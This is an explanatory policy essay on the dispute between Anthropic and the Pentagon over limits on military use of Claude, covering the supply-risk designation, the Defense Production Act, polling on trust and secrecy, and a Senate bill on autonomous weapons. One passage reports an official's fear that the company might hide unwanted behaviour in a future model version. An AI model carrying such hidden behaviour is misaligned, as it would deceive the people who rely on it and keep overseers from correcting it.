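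OpenAI has as much reason as Anthropic to worry about the majority's definition of "manipulate". Under that definition, OpenAI manipulates its models, because it trains them to refuse some requests and its contract for classified networks gives it full discretion over its safety filters. The Pentagon has accepted this arrangement, so OpenAI faces no immediate threat. But if a future Secretary demanded a model that almost never refuses, and OpenAI said no, the law would allow the same response. Google's position is safer, since its reported contract obliges it to help adjust its filters when the government asks.

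Keeping the limits only in the contract gives no protection, as Anthropic found with Claude Gov. According to the National Law Review, the danger extends well beyond AI to any developer that can push updates to an application.

The ban applies to contractors through a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, that forbids them to use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review asks whether this covers an accounting or human resources system that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports military work. Contractors are also getting requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products, and some may stop using the products entirely to be safe. If enough do, the designation will have some of the effect of the boycott that the government admitted it had no power to order.

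Anthropic's main argument for a rehearing is that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The ruling doesn't make refusal illegal, and a company with no government customers and few among defence contractors loses little by refusing. A company already inside military systems has much more to lose, because refusing new terms may now lose it its work for every defence contractor as well as its own contract. Some companies will accept the terms and others may decide not to sell to the military at all, which would leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers.

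Judge Lin's ruling gives some protection to a supplier that criticises the government in public. But a future Secretary can avoid much of that obstacle by using the 2018 law, writing the memorandum before announcing the result, and citing only the refused contract term. A court would then have far less evidence of retaliation, whatever the real motive was.

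## Who has the authority to set the limits

The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation partly because it thought the Secretary of War was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology. That ruling covers who may exclude a supplier, which is a narrower question than who ought to decide what the military does with a frontier model. Both sides' answers to the wider question sound obvious at first, but less so once the reasoning is written out step by step.

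### The government's argument

In his post of 27 February, Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Emil Michael had made the same argument more calmly to reporters earlier that month. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), he said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply. He thought a company that added its own policies would take over work that belongs to elected officials. He also said the Pentagon wanted guardrails, provided they suited military work.

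The America First Policy Institute filed a brief making the same case to the D.C. Circuit. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, wrote that "operational control can't rest with a private permission structure". The argument has three steps:

1. Decisions about the use of force belong to officials who answer to voters.
2. A supplier that restricts what the military may do with a tool is making a decision about the use of force.
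3. Suppliers don't answer to voters, so they may not impose such restrictions.

Hardly anyone disputes the claim about officials. Amodei accepted it in his February statement and added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. But the claim leaves open which officials. Hegseth and Michael are appointees who answer to voters through the president who chose them and the Senate that confirmed them. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, but it gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them. Limits that Congress set for the Pentagon would be at least as democratic as limits the Pentagon set for itself.

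### Declining to sell and holding a veto

The claim that a supplier's restriction is a decision about force is much more doubtful. If a haulage firm won't carry ammunition and the army hires another firm, the first firm hasn't decided whether the guns get their shells. It would have decided that if it owned the only lorries within reach and refused on the morning of an attack. So whether a refusal amounts to a veto depends mainly on whether the buyer has an alternative and how much warning it gets.

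Anthropic's two bans were in the terms that the Pentagon accepted in July 2025. In *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that an army may reasonably refuse to let a contract limit its actions, but that it should then not sign such a contract. The officials who accepted the terms had the authority to do so and were accountable for that decision.

The military had few alternatives to Claude. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Claude was then the only model in the military's most sensitive work, and a defence official complained that "they are that good". Replacing it took about seven months. If Anthropic had been able to switch Claude off, its refusal would therefore have been closer to a veto for part of 2026 than its defenders admit.

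Anthropic's willingness to make exceptions didn't help. Under a fixed ban, an officer knows in advance to use a different tool. An officer who has to call the company and wait for an answer is asking for permission, which Hegseth rejected when he told Amodei that no company could object to individual uses. If Michael's disputed account of the missile conversation is right, Anthropic's attempt to make its limits flexible made them look more like a veto.

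The institute doesn't claim that companies must sell to the military. Thayer accepts that a company may "decline its business" and objects only to one that becomes embedded in military systems and then keeps a veto over lawful operations. O'Neill argues that a firm can't market itself as indispensable and then choose when the country may use its product. The point about reliance is fair, because people who encourage others to depend on them shouldn't withdraw without notice. But it supports a long handover, which Anthropic offered, more than giving up limits that both sides had signed.

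### Secret uses and rules the executive can rewrite

Voters can punish a decision only if they hear about it. In the late 1960s the CIA began a secret programme against opponents of the Vietnam War. The public learned of it from the reporter Seymour Hersh in December 1974, after Lyndon Johnson had died and Richard Nixon had resigned. The free-speech group FIRE (2026) cites Hersh's story in a court brief supporting Anthropic.

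Members of some congressional committees receive classified briefings, which preserves some accountability despite the secrecy. But they don't necessarily see the terms on which the Pentagon buys a model. According to Rosen, OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their safeguards in a hurry, in private and without congressional oversight.

Secrecy weakens the company's position too. Alexander points out that Anthropic couldn't accept "all lawful uses" and then challenge an illegal order in court, because it would probably be unable even to mention the order. He admits that the same problem would arise if the Pentagon signed Anthropic's terms and then ignored them.

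Michael's appeal to democratic rules also works better for surveillance than for weapons. He said the surveillance laws had "been run through the democratic process", which is true of FISA, although FISA doesn't cover data that agencies buy. On autonomy, he could cite only the department's own regulations. The Pentagon can replace the main one, Directive 3000.09, without a vote in Congress.

A president who rewrites a directive is using authority that an election gave him, and the voters may have wanted the change. In that sense the directive is under democratic control. But it can't restrain the president, because he can change it whenever it gets in his way. Michael objected to Anthropic's policy because it went "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract also went beyond what Congress had passed.

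### The company's argument

Anthropic's case also has steps:

1. A company may choose what it sells and on what terms, unless a law provides otherwise.
2. Nobody has to help with something that they believe is wrong.
3. The maker of a new technology knows more than the buyer about where it fails.
4. So a company may restrict the uses of its model, and a buyer who dislikes the restrictions may go elsewhere.

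Freedom of contract protects both sides. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor. Critics sometimes argue that citizens owe the military more than the law requires. Alexander replies that the social contract consists of the Constitution and the laws, which include freedom of conscience. If a law compelled Anthropic to help, he thinks the company should obey or accept the punishment for civil disobedience.

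A company's claim of conscience should be treated with some care. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Its founders and many of its staff presumably believe that, but its investors may care more about revenue. FIRE makes a legal argument that doesn't depend on a corporate conscience. It argues that people at Anthropic shaped how Claude answers and what it refuses, so the First Amendment protects those choices much as it protects an editor's. This argument fits a demand to retrain the model better than it fits the Pentagon's actual demand, because the two bans on Claude Gov existed only in the contract and removing them would not have changed what the model wrote.

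Anthropic's knowledge of Claude supports the weapons ban much better than the surveillance ban. Amodei gave Michael one technical reason for the surveillance ban, which was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But his main reason was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He may well be right, though this is a judgment about law and politics, and building a model doesn't make anyone an expert in either.

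The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, concludes that companies should have a larger role in governing AI because they know their systems in detail and often respond to risks faster than governments. It admits that safeguards inside a model are a crude way to control behaviour, and that the Pentagon had a legitimate worry about refusals.

### Objections to company limits

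Amodei's critics are right that nobody elected him. That matters less if Anthropic is deciding only its own conduct, as a newspaper decides what it prints, but it matters more as the number of possible suppliers falls. The usual defence of freedom of contract is that a buyer who is refused can find another seller. Where the buyer can't, the law often requires the seller to serve everyone, as it did with railways and telephone companies.

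In February 2026 the Pentagon could find another seller. Michael himself counted at least four "national champions", and OpenAI signed on the day of the break. If every maker of frontier models had refused, decisions by a few companies would have left the state without a capability it thought essential. Alexander argues that in that case the Pentagon should use an inferior product and ask itself why the makers of the good ones won't work with it. That is reasonable advice when the dispute is about mass surveillance, but few voters would accept it if the dispute were about stopping missiles.

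An opinion piece for Fox News proposes that the government own its core military algorithms instead of leasing them. Owning a copy would end the government's dependence on the companies until the copy fell behind. Staying at the frontier would be far more expensive. Michael estimated that the American companies were together investing a trillion dollars over several years, which is roughly what the Pentagon spends in a year.

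A company can also change its limits when its interests change. Google dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025. Anthropic's general usage policy, as quoted by Breaking Defense, prohibits using Claude to design weapons or to track people for "battlefield management applications". Its policy for the Pentagon's contractors was looser, and during the talks Anthropic gave up most of the remaining limits. Each concession was probably reasonable, but together they show that the public can't count on a company's limits to last. A company could just as easily tighten them. The Center for American Progress noted in February that Anthropic expected to sell shares to the public, which would give it many more owners with their own views on how much its principles should matter.

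### How other suppliers limit their products

A company that builds missiles for the Pentagon works to the government's specification and has no say in how they are used. Semafor reports that the military wants the same arrangement for AI and believes the buyer should decide how a model is used, as with any other technology or weapon.

Arms makers do constrain the military, though, mostly by keeping technical data to themselves. Lockheed Martin and its partners hold much of the data for the F-35 fighter, so the armed forces can't do some repairs themselves. Governments that sell arms go further and restrict what buyers may do with them. The United States lets foreign buyers use American weapons only for certain purposes, such as self-defence, and for much of the war in Ukraine it did not allow Ukrainian forces to fire its long-range missiles deep into Russia. Switzerland refused to let Germany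 pass on Swiss-made ammunition for anti-aircraft guns to Ukraine, and a German manufacturer then set up its own production line. The buyers accepted the limits or found another source, but because governments set those limits, these cases show only that an army can operate under a supplier's conditions and has good reason to dislike them.

Software licences are a closer comparison. Sun Microsystems had customers acknowledge that Java was not designed or intended for running nuclear facilities, and similar clauses in other commercial licences mentioned weapons systems. These clauses were mainly meant to protect the seller from lawsuits. Since 1994 federal law has required agencies to prefer commercial products where they can, and procurement rules generally require them to accept a software company's usual licence unless it conflicts with the law or doesn't meet their needs. The Pentagon's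 complaint about Claude falls under that exception, which allows an agency to buy something else or negotiate.

TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) argues that the Pentagon turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a security finding. The associations warn that if agencies can do that, their members will reconsider whether selling to the government is worth the risk.

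Anthropic sometimes describes its limits as a manufacturer would. According to the district court, the usage policy covers "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Engineers find an aircraft's limits on speed and wing load by testing it close to them, and those limits apply whatever the mission is. Amodei told Michael that the ban on autonomous weapons rested on what Anthropic knew from training and testing Claude. But the company had not tested the model for that use, and Amodei's public statement gave no error rate at which it would count as ready. A pilot can also exceed an aircraft's limits in an emergency and have mechanics inspect the airframe afterwards, whereas an officer who ignored Anthropic's ban would have put a contractor in breach.

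Anthropic could have given the Pentagon measured error rates and left the decision to commanders. The Pentagon would have found this approach easier to accept, but it would have protected civilians only to the extent that commanders heeded the error rates.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government a way to override a company's refusal. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic with it in February, he probably meant Title I, which lets the president direct private companies.

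*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains what Title I of the act might compel. Rozenshtein, the law professor who had doubts about OpenAI's terms, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The most familiar power lets the president put government orders ahead of others. Agencies use it regularly, but it would not have helped here because the Pentagon was not waiting for Claude. Two broader powers let the president make a company accept a contract, and allocate materials and services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and has barely used it since.

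With these powers the Pentagon could have made either of two demands.

The milder demand was for Claude without the contractual bans. The government would call this the same product on different terms. Anthropic would answer that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without a usage policy, so the government was ordering a product that didn't exist. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government. The copy of Claude Gov already on the Pentagon's networks would have needed no alteration, which also supports the government's position.

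The harsher demand was that Anthropic retrain Claude without its safeguards. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Defense Production Act doesn't clearly let the president order one. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on a different and weaker law, and a magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order. Forced retraining would also raise the free-speech question that FIRE wants the courts to decide.

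A company that disobeys an order under the act faces criminal penalties, so Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and asked a court to intervene. Hegseth never issued an order. Rozenshtein suspected that Hegseth didn't need to win in court, because a credible threat might have been enough to make the company give in. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to this use of the law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Warren saying that Congress had not passed the act so that Trump and Hegseth could "extort American companies".

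Amodei called Hegseth's two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as essential and the other as dangerous. But a government can need a factory and distrust its owner without contradicting itself. In 1950, it could have used the Defense Production Act to take the factory. Congress let the act's requisition power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so under what remains of the act the president can only order the owner to keep working.

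An order under the act would have been one of the Pentagon's worst options if it really expected sabotage. Michael said he feared that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in the next version of Claude. An order would have left Anthropic in charge of making that version and given it a new grievance.

Still, the act has some merit as a way of settling who has authority. Alexander thought using it would have been less bad than the designation, because the administration would have had to coerce an American company publicly and take the political damage, which he thinks is how the system should work. The act also undercuts the claim that suppliers may not set limits, because Congress would have had no reason to let the president compel companies that already had a duty to comply.

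### Leaving it to Congress

Some commentators think neither Hegseth nor Amodei should decide these limits. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the rules for military AI. He argues that if it had legislated on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military and there would have been no threats. Rosen similarly argues that contracts can't replace a legal framework, and that the United States is using frontier models in war without one. Even Michael said new policies were a matter for the president, Congress and the agencies.

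A statute would bind the Pentagon as well as its suppliers, and a new Secretary couldn't rewrite it. It would also apply equally to every supplier. The Internet Governance Project worries that a company that sets limits will lose work to a competitor that doesn't, and it wants laws that protect such companies from retaliation.

The usual reply is that Congress is slow. Congress took nearly four years to pass FISA after Hersh's story about the CIA. The Defense Production Act lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and Congress then renewed it for a few months at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would confine the Act's Title I powers to declared emergencies. The bill cleared committee 41–0 in April but had no companion in the Senate as of August. In late October, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), Congress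 still had to finish the annual defence bill and had until 11 December to keep the government funded. Hegseth, meanwhile, wants new models in service within 30 days of release.

Critics also doubt that Congress knows enough to set the limits. It abolished its own technology assessment office in 1995, so members depend heavily on what companies and agencies tell them, and most never see the classified uses. The Pentagon and the AI companies are both better informed.

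Neither objection rules out legislation, because Congress doesn't have to regulate the models themselves. It could decide whether a person must approve an attack on people, or whether agencies may buy Americans' location records, and new model releases would not make those rules outdated. Members can understand these questions without knowing how a language model works. They would still have to define terms that the Pentagon and the companies have failed to agree on, which some bills now before Congress try to do.

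Congress might also side with the Pentagon and authorise uses that Anthropic refuses to support. Michael's democratic argument would then be much stronger, since the company would be adding its own policy to one that elected legislators had chosen. But a law that permits the military to do something doesn't require any company to sell it the tools to do it. Anthropic could still decline, and if Congress wanted to take away that choice, its members would have to vote to compel the company and defend that decision to their constituents.

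## Public trust when the uses are secret

Even if Congress wrote the limits into law, voters would have to trust the military to follow them, because most of the disputed uses happen on networks that voters can't see. The Pentagon said in February that it had no intention of using AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said its contract and safeguards would prevent both. Pollsters have mostly asked people whether they like the policy, rather than whether they believe these statements.

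### Trust, trustworthiness and approval

To trust someone is to rely on them without being able to make sure of the result. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures on trust, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which depends on honesty, competence and reliability. She thinks that more trust is a poor goal in itself, since people who trust a fraud are worse off than people who don't. People should trust only the trustworthy, and for that they need evidence they can judge.

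Most Americans could distrust the Pentagon even if it kept every promise it makes about AI, and the public could trust a company that does not know how the military uses its model. Trust is also different from approval, since a voter may want the military to use AI for surveillance and still doubt that officials will stay within the rules.

Five groups have to rely on these promises, for different things. Citizens rely on the government not to turn the models on them and to kill only lawful targets. A company's customers and employees rely on what it tells them about its military work. Soldiers need software that works and a supplier that won't withdraw it. Allied governments need to know that Washington won't suddenly ban software they share with the US, or use it on their citizens.

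### Who should set the limits

Pollsters asked Americans several times in early 2026 whether companies or the military should set the limits on military use of AI. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports a Morning Consult survey taken two days before Trump's order against Anthropic. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) followed in March, around the time Anthropic sued.

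| Poll | Sample and dates | Choice offered | Company | Military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 1,976 adults, 25 February | Companies may restrict uses such as domestic surveillance, or must give the military full access | 53% | 29% |
| YouGov | US adults, 6–9 March | Companies may restrict military use, or the military may use the tools any way it wants | 44% | 25% |
| Change Research, general question | 1,541 registered voters, 8–12 March | The company decides, the two compromise, or the military may use the technology regardless | 42% | 17% |
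| Change Research, named dispute | Same voters | Anthropic's position or Hegseth's | 47% | 31% |

The company led on every question in the table, by 16 to 25 points, though many people were undecided. The answers also depended on the wording. When ITIF asked a question that didn't mention what the military might lose, 67% of respondents said that companies have a responsibility to set limits even if the government disagrees. When the question set this against full access for national security, 53% agreed. On Change Research's general question, 23% chose a compromise, an option that the other questions in the table didn't offer.

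Support within each party changed more. Republican support for the company was 43% in ITIF's poll, 24% in YouGov's and 14% when Change Research named Anthropic and Hegseth, while Democratic support rose from 58% to 64% to 78%. People may have inferred from the names which side their party was on. But the president also attacked Anthropic between the first two polls, and the samples differed, so wording can't explain the whole change.

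Public opinion also varies with the type of use. In a 6–8 March poll of 1,251 likely voters released by the advocacy group Demand Progress (2026), 53% said the government should not be able to compel unrestricted access to AI for military operations, and 66% said the same about analysing Americans' personal data.

### Weapons and surveillance

In ITIF's survey, 79% of respondents, including 81% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats, said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. While 21% wanted the country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49% preferred to research them without deploying them.

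The size of the minority that opposes human control over AI weapons depends on the question. For Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 adults on 6–8 March. Only 11% disagreed that decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment", and 13% opposed requiring an operator's approval. Yet 29% agreed that AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to take a life. The last question allows for rare cases, such as a ship under missile attack, and was clumsily worded, with degrees of agreement as the answers to a "do you believe" question.

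Americans are more likely to support AI-enabled autonomous weapons if other countries develop them first. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025, before the dispute. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 39% supported developing the weapons and 48% were opposed. If other countries developed them first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. Strong support rose by 13 points to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The headline names China, but the published question was about other countries in general.

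Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, found that 45% supported and 44% opposed the military "using AI in surveillance for security purposes". When Americans for Responsible Innovation asked whether the government should be allowed to "continuously track and analyze the communications and movements of American citizens", 62% said no. Both descriptions could fit the same programme, and an official who wanted public backing would use the first while a critic would use the second.

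Quinnipiac also asked about using AI "to select military targets", which 51% opposed and 36% supported. Some respondents may have imagined a machine that decides alone, and others a list of targets that officers check. The Pentagon says its AI does not select targets, so the Pentagon's supporters could dismiss the 51% as opposition to something the military doesn't do.

People in other countries also object to killing without human control. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analysed a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. The survey described six uses of military AI, ranging from non-lethal advice to fully autonomous lethal force, which was the least popular in every country. A belief that AI is beneficial predicted support for military AI better than moral objections to lethal autonomy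 did. This may mean that many people have no settled view on military AI and answer from their experience of chatbots.

Few Americans have had much reason to form such a view. In ITIF's February survey, only 12% had heard "a lot" about the dispute with Anthropic, and 56% had heard little or nothing. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) reports a later survey by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, in which 8% had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran.

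Who sponsors a poll also matters. Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for AI safeguards, and its president is Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel who doubted OpenAI's terms. Rocco (2026), in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, mentions that Carson signed a letter asking Congress to investigate Anthropic's designation. The full poll questions are public, so readers can catch mistakes. Common Dreams' *Americans Agree*, an opinion piece, says that 76% in the group's poll opposed letting the government force companies to provide unrestricted access for surveillance. In the published results, 76% is the share who were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented surveillance.

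### How little trust there is

About 27% of respondents to a survey by Americans for Responsible Innovation had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them or violating Americans' rights. About 60% had not much or none.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The question was about AI in general, not military contracts. When ITIF asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions, 14% chose the military, 14% chose AI companies, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, and 25% weren't sure.

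Many of the people who want Anthropic to be able to refuse the Pentagon probably don't trust Anthropic much either. They may prefer that two institutions they distrust can block each other, rather than have one decide alone. If so, a company that cites these polls as evidence of public confidence in its judgment is misreading them.

### Customers, employees, soldiers and allies

Some customers acted within a day. Americans' deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from Friday 27 to Saturday 28 February, according to Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026). From then until 3 March, daily deletions averaged three times the level of the previous 30 days. That week, Claude passed ChatGPT in American phone downloads for the first time (Newsday, 2026).

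These figures show a real reaction, but they don't establish a large loss of users, because a small number can triple and still be small. Deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and people who downloaded Claude may have kept ChatGPT. The attack on Iran began the same Saturday, so some people may have been reacting to the war as well as to the contract.

Employees also objected. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) describes a 26 February letter in which more than 100 Google workers asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, for limits like Anthropic's on military use of Google's Gemini models. Employees at rival labs signed open letters supporting Anthropic. Also on 26 February, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would seek the same two limits as Anthropic.

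In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, and the company let the contract lapse. This time Google signed a classified agreement two months after workers sent a letter raising concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The reported terms mention both subjects, but Alex Turner of Google DeepMind considered the wording legally meaningless. Letters like these are a poor guide to what most employees think, since people who worry about their jobs may not sign. Most AI company employees also lack security clearances, so they know little more than the public about what the military does with their work.

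There is little evidence about how much soldiers trust military AI. Change Research found that voters from military families sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 44% to 35%, a narrower margin than among all voters, but soldiers' relatives don't necessarily use the software themselves. If the BBC's sources were right that people kept using Claude in Maven for months after Hegseth's order, those users presumably trusted the tool, whatever they thought of the company.

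Allied governments have more specific worries. Rosen points out that Britain's Ministry of Defence gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir, so an American decision to remove them could disrupt British work, and nobody has settled who would pay for the change. Neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's forbids mass surveillance of foreigners, so British and German citizens have no such promise from either company to trust.

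### The added sentences of 2 March

OpenAI added its two sentences on surveillance three days after signing the classified agreement and two days after publishing excerpts. Common Dreams, which opposes the deal, attributes the change to a backlash and quotes Altman admitting that the deal was "rushed" and that "the optics don't look good". OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible and that the Pentagon shared its commitment.

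The content of the change is better evidence of public pressure than its timing. Critics had complained that the law lets agencies buy Americans' data, and the new text addresses purchases directly. But OpenAI's employees or lawyers might have raised the same gap privately. The Pentagon was also still negotiating with Anthropic that week, so it may have had its own reasons to settle the wording. It may have agreed easily because it had no such surveillance planned, in which case the pressure clarified the wording without changing the Pentagon's plans. The public record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The new text didn't calm customers immediately, since Sensor Tower found that uninstalls rose another 8% on 3 March.

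Outsiders could criticise the first version only because OpenAI had published part of it. They had seen much less of Google's contract, and no revision of it is publicly known. Comparing two companies doesn't prove that publication leads to revisions, but a company that expects criticism now has a reason to publish less. The full OpenAI contract is still secret, so readers must also trust the company that nothing else in it weakens the two sentences.

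### Why a quiet year proves little

A promise about a public programme becomes more believable as time passes without a scandal, because reporters, auditors or the people affected would probably have noticed a breach. Secrecy removes most of this effect. Suppose a citizen is 90% sure that the Pentagon will keep a promise, and then a year passes with no news of a breach. The detection rates here are invented:

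- If outsiders would discover 80% of breaches within a year, the citizen's confidence should rise to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20), or about 98%.
- If they would discover only 5%, it should rise to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.95), or about 90.5%.

A sceptic who starts at 30% would reach only about 31% in the second case. So the Pentagon can't win over people who distrust it by behaving well in secret, which is unfair if it does behave well. It also loses little trust by behaving badly in secret until someone leaks the details, as Edward Snowden did in 2013.

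Companies' assurances can be just as impossible to check when nothing is classified. The Guardian reported in February that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had increased the data it stored on Microsoft's Azure cloud from 400 terabytes to nearly 1,400 in six months, and was using Microsoft's AI tools to search images and video. According to Common Dreams, Microsoft answered that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians and that it did "not believe" the agency was doing this. That may well be true, but Microsoft could have said it whether or not it had checked.

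Since the public can't check a promise about secret uses, it has to trust someone who can. Whoever checks needs access to the classified records, enough technical skill to understand them, no stake in the answer, and permission to tell the public when something is wrong. OpenAI says it has the access and skill to "independently verify" its red lines, but it also wants to keep the customer, and secrecy rules limit what its staff may disclose. The working group the Pentagon announced in March was to consist of AI labs, cloud providers and the department's own officials, all of them buyers or sellers. Congress, courts and inspectors are more plausible candidates, if they can get access.

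### What needs to stay secret

The military has good reasons to keep many of its uses of AI secret. An enemy who learned which intelligence a model receives could stop producing it or falsify it. In the WARBENCH test, contradictory reports made Claude's decisions much worse. A published list of requests that a model refuses would show an enemy how to slow down an American headquarters. Disclosing details of a planned strike could get the crew killed. Rosen notes that the public quarrel with Anthropic gave rivals "a significant intelligence dividend" about where American rules on military AI are contested and how quickly they can change.

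O'Neill's work also partly supports secrecy. She argued in her Reith Lectures that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that forcing institutions to publish everything may not make them more honest. People trust doctors who keep secrets. Officials who openly say that an operation is classified give the public no reason to distrust their other statements, unlike officials who give false reassurances.

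But these reasons apply much more strongly to operations than to rules. An enemy would learn something useful from a rule that a person must approve every attack on people, namely that American drones may be slower to fire, but far less than from a target list. The Pentagon already publishes Directive 3000.09, which suggests that it doesn't consider such rules too dangerous to reveal. A foreign army would learn almost nothing from a rule on whether agencies may feed Americans' location records to a model.

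Officials also disclose operational details when it helps their case. Mother Jones reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, wrote in June that xAI's Grok had enabled American forces to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran campaign. The disclosure was part of the administration's argument that Elon Musk's data centres matter to national security. Press accounts had credited Claude with similar work in the same war, and the public cannot check either claim.

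## Rules set by legislatures and by treaty

If Congress banned a use, every "any lawful use" contract would exclude it without renegotiation. The ban would also cover software that the Pentagon wrote itself or built from a freely available model, where no supplier is in a position to object.

A statute is also harder to change than a Pentagon directive or a company's policy, because repealing an act of Congress takes public votes in both chambers and usually the president's signature.

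Congress can't make officials obey its laws, though. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to listen to some international calls without the court approval that FISA required, and his lawyers argued that his powers as commander in chief allowed this. The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005. The statute still mattered, since critics could name the law Bush had bypassed, and in January 2007 the administration put the programme under the FISA court's supervision.

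A law also limits only what its wording covers. If Congress requires "appropriate" human judgment, the Pentagon still decides what is appropriate.

### What the Senate committee would require

Congress would most likely make such rules through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy law it has passed every year for more than six decades. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft for 2027 on 10 June. Section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. The section opens with a policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight, and it does not ban autonomous weapons.

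Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The committee defines this as the ability to understand the weapon through training, to supervise and stop it, and to ensure that its use is legal. The Secretary would have to make sure, "to the maximum extent practicable", that:

- operators can supervise the weapon during a mission;
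- they can intervene or stop it at every stage;
- they can take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it;
- they can see enough of its status and logic to understand what it is doing;
- it keeps records of its target data, its logic and the operators' actions, so that investigators can review an attack afterwards.

The first three requirements apply only "when appropriate given system design". The maker of a missile that can't be recalled could argue that a recall isn't appropriate to its design. The record-keeping requirement has no such exception. Good records would let an investigator work out how long an officer spent on each target before approving it, which the public doesn't know about the Iran campaign.

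The section also goes further than the directive by covering AI that helps validate a target or decide whether to attack it. That would seem to include a language model that ranks targets in Maven. But the committee also exempted "systems that are not weapon systems", and the Pentagon could argue that Maven is exempt. If a case reached a court, it would probably reject that reading because it would make the coverage of targeting software almost meaningless.

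The strike on the school in Minab is a useful test of section 1647. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, relay the view of Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, that Maven directed the missile there because of old information. The building had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016, but people had "failed to update a database". If Baker is right, officers could have understood, supervised and been able to stop the system, and still have approved the strike. The committee's general duty to take "deliberate steps to ensure accuracy" might cover outdated data, and the records would show who had relied on it. Section 1647 would therefore have helped the investigators, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the children's deaths.

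### Who would approve and test the weapons

The Arms Control Association describes the text as writing the directive's review process into law, but the committee's version is weaker in one respect. The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon. Under section 1647, the under secretary for research and engineering, or someone else the Secretary chooses, would verify it in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The weapon would no longer need the under secretary for policy's approval. Emil Michael, who holds the research post, could therefore verify a weapon both before development and before the military fields it.

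The text is stricter in another respect, because each verification would expire after three years. Weapons that had been through the old review, or had been exempt from it, would need a new one. But a "substantially similar variant" of a verified system would count as verified, which could matter a lot for frontier models. The Pentagon would be tempted to call a new version of a model a variant if it did the same job through the same software, even though it may fail in different ways.

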